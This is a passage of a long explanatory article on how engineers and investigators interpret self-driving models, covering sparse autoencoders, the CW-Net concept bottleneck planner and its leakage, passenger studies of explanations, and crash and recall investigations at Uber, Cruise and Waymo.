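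Even when engineers correctly identify a shortcut, switching it off may be a mistake. PlanT 2.0 needs the traffic cones to get past ordinary roadworks. If engineers switched off an internal cone feature, the car might no longer swerve needlessly around the mailbox, but it would probably also stop avoiding the roadworks. Zeroing a feature does not teach the model the correct reason to swerve, and teaching it that usually requires new training data.

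To show convincingly that a repair works, engineers would therefore need more than a better average score. They would need to choose the feature on one set of drives and state in advance which scenes should change, then check on new drives, in closed loop, that those scenes improve, that the others stay the same and that switching off random features has less effect. None of the driving studies described here does all of this. Other researchers also cannot easily repeat the GTRS experiment, since Tao and colleagues found no public code or trained autoencoders for it in November 2026.

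### What the dictionary leaves out

Motzkus and Bernhard accept that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible. A feature without a name can still affect the path, as the three they switched off did. Gagvani and colleagues excluded 125 of their 384 features from the grouping because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, or about 530 of 106,360. That is reasonable when calculating correlations, but it would also exclude a shortcut that the model uses only beside an overturned lorry.

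Autoencoders also fail to rebuild part of a model's activity. In the models Tao and colleagues studied, standard sparse autoencoders captured between 47% and 80% of the variance, depending on the model and the training data. Better reconstruction did not reliably give more meaningful features. One type of autoencoder rebuilt the activity less well than the standard type, but its features matched cars, roads and traffic lights better overall.

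Even a small reconstruction error can affect driving. One of the autoencoders that Motzkus and Bernhard rejected captured 87% of the variance, yet inserting it cut the driving score from 0.524 to 0.151. Their chosen autoencoder still leaves a difference of 0.0025 between the original and rebuilt vectors, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity. When Panda and colleagues removed objects from Alpamayo 1's view, the typical change at the handover to the trajectory component was 0.0002 on the same measure. These are different models, but the comparison suggests that a change large enough to affect a path could be lost in an autoencoder's error.

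Replacing the whole vector with its reconstruction can disturb the model. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution from the original vector, as Tao and colleagues do. This keeps the part of the vector that the reconstruction misses, so the car drives as before, but any shortcut in that part remains unexplained.

An autoencoder placed before the scoring heads shows which features reach them, but not how the heads use them. A head may combine two harmless features in a harmful way. The dictionary could also have clean features for "warning sign" and "barrier" while the planner after it responds only to the sign. Switching off one of several similar features, such as those for a car ahead, may change little because the others can substitute for it.

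An autoencoder can nevertheless reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, because it is trained without a list of shortcuts to look for. Once the link between a car ahead and the traffic-light rating is visible, an engineer can build scenes to test it. But if an engineer examines all 256 features of a driving model and finds none that follows the warning sign, they can't tell whether the model ignores the sign or responds to it through a mislabelled feature, several features at once or activity that the dictionary doesn't capture.

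## On-road trials and studies of drivers and passengers

Engineers can choose named concepts in advance and build them into a driving model, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder come without names. The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, uses concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". Experiments on a model alone can show whether an explanation is faithful, but not how people use it. CW-Net has also run on a real car, with a safety driver who could read the concepts on a display.

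Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described CW-Net in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published a revised version with further online studies on 2 September 2026.

### A planner that has to use named concepts

The planner scores candidate trajectories and picks the best. Let x be the scene, τ a candidate trajectory, E the part of the network that converts both into an internal result, and S the final stage. In general form, the original planner calculates

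score(τ) = S(E(x, τ)).

CW-Net inserts a concept classifier, G, before the final stage:

score(τ) = S′(G(E(x, τ))).

G turns the internal result into a list of probabilities, one for each concept, and the final stage S′ uses only this list. The probabilities have to differ between candidate trajectories, or every candidate would get the same score. For example, a trajectory that passes close to a cyclist should have a higher probability for "close to cyclist" than one that stays farther away.

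The researchers froze the original network E, so its numerical settings did not change. They trained the added parts to predict the labelled concepts and reproduce the original planner's decisions. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts.

Forcing every decision through a short list of concepts could easily make a car drive worse. Kenny and colleagues checked for this on nuPlan, the collection of recorded drives. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Momchil Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of Kenny's senior co-authors, puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%.

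A parallel version of CW-Net reports concepts but does not steer the car. Like the probes described earlier, it may read out information that the planner does not use.

### Three unexpected stops

The team tested CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track. Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. However, a person was driving when the team made the public-road recordings for one of its online studies, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The planner was an earlier, experimental one with known gaps, so its mistakes are not evidence about Motional's current cars.

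In one case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. CW-Net's display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped.

That follow-up test rules out the driver's explanation, but it supports CW-Net's explanation less directly. Something else at the same spot, such as a kerb or a marking on the ground, could have both stopped the car and raised the value of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle". A more direct test would hold that value near zero and check whether the planner then chose to drive on. Tomov attributes the imaginary vehicle to the planner's past training data. CW-Net cannot establish this, because it shows that a concept has a high value but not what in the scene raised it.

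In another case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver inferred from this that the planner had noticed the cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" was low. The driver became more cautious before anybody knew the full cause. Later analysis showed that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner to receive cyclists as an input. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup braked each time.

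Nobody could have discovered this by watching the car, because it moved correctly. Such backups make it hard to judge a planner from the outside. *Lab2Car* describes the software that Motional used to run the planner on a real car. The software converts a planner's rough trajectory into a safe, comfortable one that the car can physically follow, so the car can drive well even when its planner is choosing badly.

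The cyclist case is the best evidence that CW-Net can be useful, but the flaw was unusually simple. It was a missing input rather than a shortcut learned from data, and an engineer could have found it by checking the planner's list of inputs, without any explanation method. The display helped because the person in the driver's seat did not know how the planner was set up.

In the remaining case, from the preprint, the car stopped near parked cars. The researchers used the parallel version of CW-Net, so the concepts on the display played no part in the decision to stop. Those concepts may have matched the real cause, but this case cannot show that they controlled the car.

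Kenny and colleagues dropped another case, in which the car braked for no visible reason, because the cause turned out to be the software that generates the candidate trajectories. CW-Net explains how the planner scores these trajectories. If they all include hard braking, the car will brake whatever the concepts are, and the display may show a concept that had nothing to do with the braking.

### What "causally faithful" guarantees

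Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations *causally faithful* because the planner acts only on the concepts, whereas a written explanation may have no influence on the car. This is a real advantage in the main version, where the planner cannot bypass the concept values and so cannot ignore them as ORION ignored changes to its written reasons.

But the guarantee covers only the numbers, so the names attached to them can still be wrong. The concept classifier in the preprint had a precision of 23%, meaning that when it reported a concept, it was wrong about three times out of four. It found 77% of the true cases, a measure called *recall*.

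The reports can still be useful despite their low precision, which is typical for rare events. Suppose that 1% of scenes have a stopped vehicle ahead. With these figures, a report of a stopped vehicle raises the probability of one from 1% to 23%, and the absence of a report lowers it to about 0.2%. A safety driver would have good reason to look up after a report, but would usually find no stopped vehicle.

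A concept can be wrong about the road and still faithfully explain what the planner did. This may have been true of SimLingo's mistaken descriptions of pedestrians, and it seems to have been true in the cone case. A person reading the display has to look at the road to tell whether a concept describes the road or only the planner's mistake about it.

However, the low precision is hard to reconcile with the good driving score. A planner that braked fully at every false report of a stopped vehicle would drive badly, yet CW-Net drove almost as well as the original. The final stage must therefore use the values as more than yes-or-no answers. It may respond only weakly to doubtful values, which would be sensible, or the values may contain information that their names do not describe.

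### Information hidden in a concept's value

CW-Net belongs to a family called *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to make a decision. Researchers have known for several years that these models suffer from *leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. Let C be the true label for a concept, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, Ĉ the value that the model gives it, and Y the correct decision. Leakage about the decision occurs if

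I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is the *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that the model's value for "pedestrian ahead" reveals more about the right decision than the true answer would.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show how this arises in a small example with the same logic as EITHER, the rule that brakes for a pedestrian or for brake lights. Their networks had to learn two yes/no concepts and answer yes if at least one was present. Training minimised

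λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the final answer),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ = 1, the first concept's value already depended partly on the second concept and on the final answer. With λ = 0.01, it strongly predicted both, and its values were spread more like those of the final answer than those of the concept.

For example, suppose a car's value for "pedestrian ahead" is 0.1 on an empty road, 0.4 when there are only brake lights ahead and 0.9 when there is a pedestrian. A display that reports a pedestrian above 0.5 would be right in all three scenes, but the final stage could learn to brake whenever the value exceeds 0.3. The car would then brake for brake lights because they raise the pedestrian value, even though the display correctly reported no pedestrian.

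Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage, including concept values that can hold too much detail, weak training on the concepts and an incomplete list of concepts. CW-Net's values are probabilities, which can hold such detail. Its list of concepts is unlikely to cover everything that matters in traffic, and training the added parts to copy the original planner rewards them for passing on any other information that planner used. Tomov presents the small loss of driving performance as a strength, but we would also expect a small loss if the values leaked. It could equally mean that the list is nearly complete, or that most candidate trajectories were good enough for the scoring to matter little.

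In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that some leakage is benign, as long as people can still correct a concept and get a better decision. The essay reasons that incomplete concept lists are normal in practice, and that a model which keeps strictly to one will often be inaccurate. It also points out that a model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain its decisions even if nothing leaks.

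That is a good argument for building accurate models, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to rule out shortcuts. If the planner at the roadworks responds to the warning sign and nobody has listed "warning sign" as a concept, the sign's influence must pass through some other value. This leakage is the flaw the engineer is trying to find. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about shortcuts are legitimate, but regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

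One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the final stage receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such *hard* concepts as an ad hoc fix. Parisini and colleagues count a model as free of leakage if it uses hard concepts and its two parts learn separately. But a planner would lose a lot of detail. Ten yes/no concepts allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so two trajectories with the same combination would get the same score even if one passed much closer to a kerb.

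Researchers can also test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests on image classifiers. In the first, the researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the images, and then retrain the model. If the model is still accurate, information about the answer must be getting through in some other way. In the second, they replace the model's concept values with the true ones. A model that uses concepts as their names suggest should do at least as well as before, while one that relies on hidden information gets worse. One established type of model leaked strongly because its final stage used information about the answer contained in continuous concept values. Both tests would suit CW-Net, with the driving score in place of accuracy.

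Even without leakage, the concept classifier can itself learn a shortcut. If signs and barriers always appear together in its training data, it can learn to recognise "lane blocked" from the sign alone. The car would move left because the value for "lane blocked" was high, and the display would show this correctly. If a barrier stood in the lane without a sign, the value would stay low and the car would drive on. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work by Margeloiu and colleagues, who found that a classifier can predict a concept accurately while using features that don't belong to it. An engineer would still have to edit the scene to find what raises a concept's value.

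### Can people predict the car better?

The preprint reports an online study of 120 people that measured how strongly they agreed with a wrong belief about why the car was behaving as it did. Their average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, so the explanations corrected much of the misunderstanding.

The effect is large, but the question is narrow, because the researchers already knew the wrong belief and had an explanation that contradicted it. A study like this cannot show how often explanations would give people new wrong beliefs in ordinary driving, which is a serious possibility when three in four reported concepts are false.

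The *Nature* version measured prediction more directly. According to The Rundown, nine Motional experts and 30 other people took part in one online study. Another study, of 99 people who passed attention checks, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. In both studies, people predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, and in the larger one this was also true for surprising events.

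Speed and steering are a useful comparison, because people who see more information of any kind may pay closer attention. However, a person was driving when the team recorded the scenes for the 99-person study, so the planner was not steering the car. People watching recordings, unlike a safety driver, also have nothing else to do. The project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner, and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

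A driver can predict what the car will do without understanding why. A driver who has learned that the car stops whenever the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" is high can correctly predict the next stop, whether the value comes from a vehicle, a kerb or leaked information. This is enough for the driver to be ready, but an engineer who wants to repair the planner needs to know which of these produced the value.

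### Wrong explanations of correct driving

People also use explanations to judge how well a car drives. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) measured this by keeping the driving the same and changing only the explanation. They used the CARLA simulator to make short videos of a car dealing with situations such as roadworks, cyclists and sudden braking ahead. Text on the dashboard and a computer voice explained each action.

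Every video had three versions. In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian, and the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. The third also gave the wrong action, merging right. Each of the 232 participants watched nine scenes in all three versions. The researchers later excluded three scenes from the analysis because the car had not driven perfectly in them.

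| Average rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Ratings of confidence in the driving fell by almost half between the accurate and the most inaccurate explanations, although the car drove the same way. They were another 0.45 points lower in scenes where the wrongly described action would have caused a crash.

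Kaufman and colleagues call the effect on confidence surprising, but the participants' reasoning was understandable. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake next time. That inference is sound if the explanation reflects what the car perceived. In this study it did not, because the researchers had written the explanations themselves, but participants had no way to know that.

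The design may exaggerate the effect, because participants saw the same scene with both a right and a wrong explanation. That makes the difference hard to miss, whereas a passenger hears only one explanation. The participants were also young (average age 23.6), and many were students. The study had no version without an explanation, so it does not show whether an accurate explanation is better than none.

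Participants could spot these errors because the pedestrian was visible on the screen. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study outside driving, by Cabitza and colleagues, in which people without expertise tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. A shortcut is even harder to notice, because a true reason, such as the closed lane at the roadworks, will probably raise confidence in the driving. Passengers' ratings could not reveal such a flaw in the study, because the driving was always good.

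### Feeling safe with a vague explanation

A manufacturer could avoid visible errors by having its cars explain less. Daniel Omeiza tested this at Oxford with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The study appears in Omeiza's doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), and in a later paper by Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024).

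Each person took three automated drives of four to six minutes, in varying order. On one drive the spoken explanations were vague, calling pedestrians "road users", all vehicles and cycles "vehicles", and traffic lights "traffic signs", without naming the colour. These terms were general enough to hide any mistakes in what the car had recognised. On another drive the explanations were specific and one of 22 contained an error, such as calling a car a van. On the third they were specific and 12 of 24 were wrong. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three drives. People could press a button during the drive whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and afterwards they answered questions on a seven-point scale.

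| Average result | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per drive | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent visible errors made people feel less safe and more anxious. People felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the difference from the drive with nearly accurate explanations is 0.04 points and far from statistically significant. With only 39 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point in either direction.

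One passenger wrote of the vague explanations that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The car's understanding was no better, but it had stopped giving details that the passenger could check. The researchers did not set the number of recognition errors on the vague drive, but doing so would have made no difference to the passengers, because the wording would have hidden fifty errors as well as one. Feeling safe on that drive is therefore not evidence of how accurately the car perceived the road.

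The specific explanations let people notice a real difference in recognition between the drives, but by design none of the recognition errors affected the driving. People who became anxious on the third drive were responding to errors that were harmless in this simulator, though on a real road a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists may well misjudge how they will move.

### Relying on a car that should not be trusted

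These studies measured whether bad explanations make people distrust a car that drives well. A good explanation may also make a safety driver trust a car that is about to fail, which is more dangerous. Psychologists call this mistake *over-reliance*, and most of the evidence on it comes from fields other than driving.

Despite its title, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is about people who answer questions with help from AI. It summarises earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that making a model easier to understand can increase people's overconfidence in it, and Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that plausible but incorrect reasons can manipulate trust. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations that show where and why a system might fail improve people's decisions about when to rely on it. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by making people engage with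 the explanation before they decided.

CW-Net's cyclist case fits the more hopeful findings. The low value for "close to cyclist" pointed to a weakness, and the driver responded with more caution. But a display can also falsely reassure a driver. If the value had been high because of leakage, or because the classifier had confused the cyclist with something else, the driver might have relaxed even though the planner was going to hit the cyclist. The classifier's recall of 77% means it also misses nearly a quarter of true cases, so a low value does not prove that the planner has ignored something.

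People are more likely to over-rely on a reassuring display when the car rarely fails. A safety driver who has seen "close to cyclist" light up correctly a hundred times will probably stop checking whether it is right. Online studies that last less than an hour can't measure this effect, and neither can ratings of trust, since high trust is appropriate if the car drives well.

### Feeling safe, predicting the car and preventing a crash

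People can become less comfortable with a self-driving car as they get better at predicting what it will do. Before the cyclist case, the safety driver had a comfortable but false belief about the planner, which the display replaced with a more accurate and less comfortable one. A company that chose its explanations by passenger satisfaction would have had reason to remove that display.

The explanations drivers prefer can differ from those that help them drive safely. Kaufman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Koo and colleagues, which told drivers what an automated car was doing, why it was doing it, or both. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, but they drove more safely when they heard both.

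Even when a prediction is correct, the driver can prevent a crash only by noticing the explanation, understanding it and deciding to act while there is still enough road left. At 25 miles per hour a car covers about 11 metres per second, so it travels about 22 metres if the driver spends two seconds interpreting a probability on a display. In the cyclist case, the car approached and stopped several times, which gave the driver a chance to learn the pattern in advance, but a driver on a public road may encounter the situation only once.

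Simple displays may work better than detailed explanations for this purpose. Omeiza and colleagues cite a study by Kunze and colleagues in which displaying the car's uncertainty at the edge of the driver's view reduced the driver's workload and improved takeovers. Such a display helps the driver act in time but gives an engineer little help in finding the cause, so one design may not serve both. Passengers in a driverless taxi usually have no wheel or pedals to use, so correctly predicting that the car will fail can prevent harm only if they can stop it or call for help.

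The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes. Researchers could test this directly without waiting for real crashes. They could put safety drivers in a simulator or on a closed track, give a random half of them the concept display, and expose each driver to one planted failure. If the display raised the share who took over in time from 60% to 80%, about 80 drivers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would also have to count unnecessary takeovers, because a driver who grabs the wheel at every false report of a stopped vehicle could cause the kind of crash the display is meant to prevent.

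## Crash investigations and recalls

After a crash on a public road, investigators must work out what the software did from whatever the car recorded. They cannot plant the flaw or choose the scene beforehand, as experimenters can, but the failures they study are real. Some official reports describe the diagnosis in detail, most fully for a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### The changing labels in Tempe

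On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The operator who was supposed to supervise the car was looking down towards her phone. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The report also reconstructs the software's behaviour, which explains why the car needed a person to prevent the crash.

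Uber's system was modular. The perception software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and the prediction software used the label to give the object a likely goal. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. The software combined this goal with the object's *tracking history*, the list of its previous positions. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

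| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
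| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software gave the woman a new label, it treated her as a new object with no previous positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate a velocity, so it could not tell that she was moving. If she was walking at 1.4 metres per second, her positions 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact would have been enough to predict that she would be about six metres further across the road when the car arrived.

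The software also predicted her path wrongly when it had some history to use. Several times between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, a label lasted long enough to provide that history. Each time, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It could predict that somebody would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

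The car had enough time to stop before hitting the pedestrian. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and still about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds. The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the crash, when only about 22 metres remained.

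The software then waited for one second, a pause Uber had programmed to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The operator received no alert when the pause began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

### What the investigators could read

The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip, so the investigators had no error message to start from. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors recorded. The investigators built their timeline from these. They could make the diagnosis because the system recorded the label and the predicted path in human-readable form and the rule connecting them was known. The report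 mentions no attribution scores, counterfactual images or other explanation method, and this part of the diagnosis didn't need one.

The labels are harder to explain. The NTSB links the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk, since Uber's design didn't account for people crossing elsewhere. This doesn't explain why the label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and other. It also doesn't establish whether engineers coded the link to crosswalks by hand or a network learned it from data, in which case it would be a shortcut. An engineer could test for such a link by adding a crosswalk to the recorded scene and running the classifier again.

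Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second pause, let braking build up four times as fast and left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. That version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

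This replay is good evidence that the new version could handle this crash, but it does not show which change was responsible. The version included other changes, and keeping the tracking history cannot explain the correct label. Uber could have separated the effects by restoring one old rule at a time and rerunning the same data. Uber also ran the replay itself. Its assurance that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms covered driving at up to 25 miles per hour, well below the car's speed in Tempe.

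### A wrong side impact in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators.

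Exponent traced the second movement to a chain of errors. Just before contact, the car's lidar sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, so the software estimated her position poorly. The collision detection system relied on that estimate and classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on. It stopped only when its wheels no longer turned consistently with one another.

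The software had also labelled the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, which resembles the problem in Tempe. Exponent could rule this out as a cause of the dragging because Cruise's collision rules treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. The wrong position did contribute to the dragging. An investigator who had seen only the camera video and the car's movements could hardly have told the two explanations apart.

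Exponent's staff spent several days at Cruise examining the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Webviz, a program that shows what each component produced but not how a network arrived at it. They also inspected the car, interviewed employees, and read the design documents and Cruise's own analysis. The public version of Exponent's analysis mentions no explanation method for neural networks, but it is heavily redacted.

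The same records can support different judgements about what the car should have done. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two reports and also criticises the car's behaviour before the collision. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was walking through its lane, because its prediction network predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian later indicated that they would collide, but the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's.

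Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her would have been enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left the robotaxi about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent's claim that most human drivers would also have failed is better supported, since it estimates that they typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

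Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that the update would have kept the car stationary after the collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) repeats this statement but describes no independent test of it. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, so further driving could not show whether the repair worked.

### Waymo's recalls

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall report with NHTSA, even if a software update can fix it. Waymo's reports are only a few pages long, so they reveal much less than the investigations in Tempe and San Francisco. The most informative is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), about cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

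The software had a feature that moved the car out of the way if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The feature had caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus and drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in incidents. By 17 November they had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

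This fault is an example of brittleness that tests of separate modules can miss. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, and the feature for clearing the way had not changed, but together they produced illegal driving. The diagnosis depended on an intermediate conclusion that people can understand, namely that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. Waymo doesn't describe how its engineers found it.

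The incidents continued after the repair. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more in November, after Waymo had announced its update. In November 2026 the agency began to examine whether the recall had worked and said that most of the reported incidents had occurred after the repair, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

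That may be less bad than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and nearly a year had passed since the repair. Even if the repair had cut incidents from ten a month to two, most would still have come after it. But the figure shows that the problem persisted. The original diagnosis may have been incomplete, or correct for only one of several faults that look the same from outside.

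The other reports are less specific about the cause. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes collisions with chains and gates to how its software detected or responded to them. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it describes a car that detected potentially impassable flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. The simulated models similarly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue. Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy.

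Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers incidents in April and May 2026 in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo writes that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, and the wording does not show which affected which cars.

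Its update addressed both by improving recognition, changing the priorities and making cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Waymo's cars entered the closures in November, after this update. A further recall followed. A remedy for closed lanes was still in development, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 vehicles were recalled and that the other recall covered cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

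NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in three of its four reports from May 2025 to July 2026 and entered "NR", for "not reported", in the fourth. Waymo mentions no explanation method in any of them. It may know much more than it wrote, but outsiders cannot tell from these reports whether a repair removed a known cause or only made the bad behaviour less frequent.

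### An investigation without labels

If the car in Tempe had used an end-to-end model, the investigators would have had the sensor recordings and a series of planned trajectories that continued straight ahead until shortly before the crash. They would have had no list of changing labels and no rule about tracking history to check. The same trajectories could have resulted whether the model failed to detect the woman, predicted that she would stop, or represented her correctly but didn't use that information in its plan.

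Many end-to-end models also output detected objects and predicted movements, which would help investigators narrow down the possible explanations. But the planning part of the network may not use those outputs. TransFuser++, for example, correctly detected a vehicle in its way, but its planning did not take the detection into account. A VLA's written reasons would give investigators another readable record, but those reasons may have little influence on the path. Investigators knew that the planner in Uber's system used the predicted path, whereas with an end-to-end model they would first have to run experiments to establish which readable outputs affect the trajectory.

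Investigators could rerun the model on the recorded scene with one change at a time. Removing the bicycle, adding a crosswalk or brightening the road might make the model brake, and a probe might show whether it had represented the woman's future position. But usually only the company has the exact version of the model and the saved inputs needed for a rerun.

Investigators would learn less from even a successful experiment than they did from Uber's rule. Once they knew that the software lost an object's history with each new label, they could infer that the same problem would affect other objects with unstable labels, on any road and at any time of day. If an end-to-end model brakes once the bicycle is removed, they learn only that the bicycle made the difference in that scene. The repair would also be less direct, because engineers cannot rewrite a single rule in such a network and would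 probably have to retrain it.

Tesla says the city-driving software in its Full Self-Driving system has been a single end-to-end network since version 12. A human driver must supervise the system in customers' cars. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. It followed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later the agency opened another investigation into traffic violations, including driving through red lights. Investigators can establish from crash records and video that failures occur in glare. To tell whether the system failed to detect the poor visibility or detected it and responded badly, they need to see the network's internal outputs or rerun it with the glare removed.

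Companies may have their own tools for part of this work. Waymo describes the Waymo Critic, which searches real and simulated driving for undesirable behaviour such as traffic violations or harsh braking. Finding a bad manoeuvre among millions of miles is a necessary first step, but Waymo does not explain how its engineers then find the cause.

### What official records leave out

The companies under investigation supplied most of the evidence in these cases. Uber's chief of staff for automated driving and a Volvo adviser were members of the NTSB group that examined the car's automation. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, could not guarantee that it was complete, and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. The findings may still be correct, but other engineers cannot check them without the underlying data.

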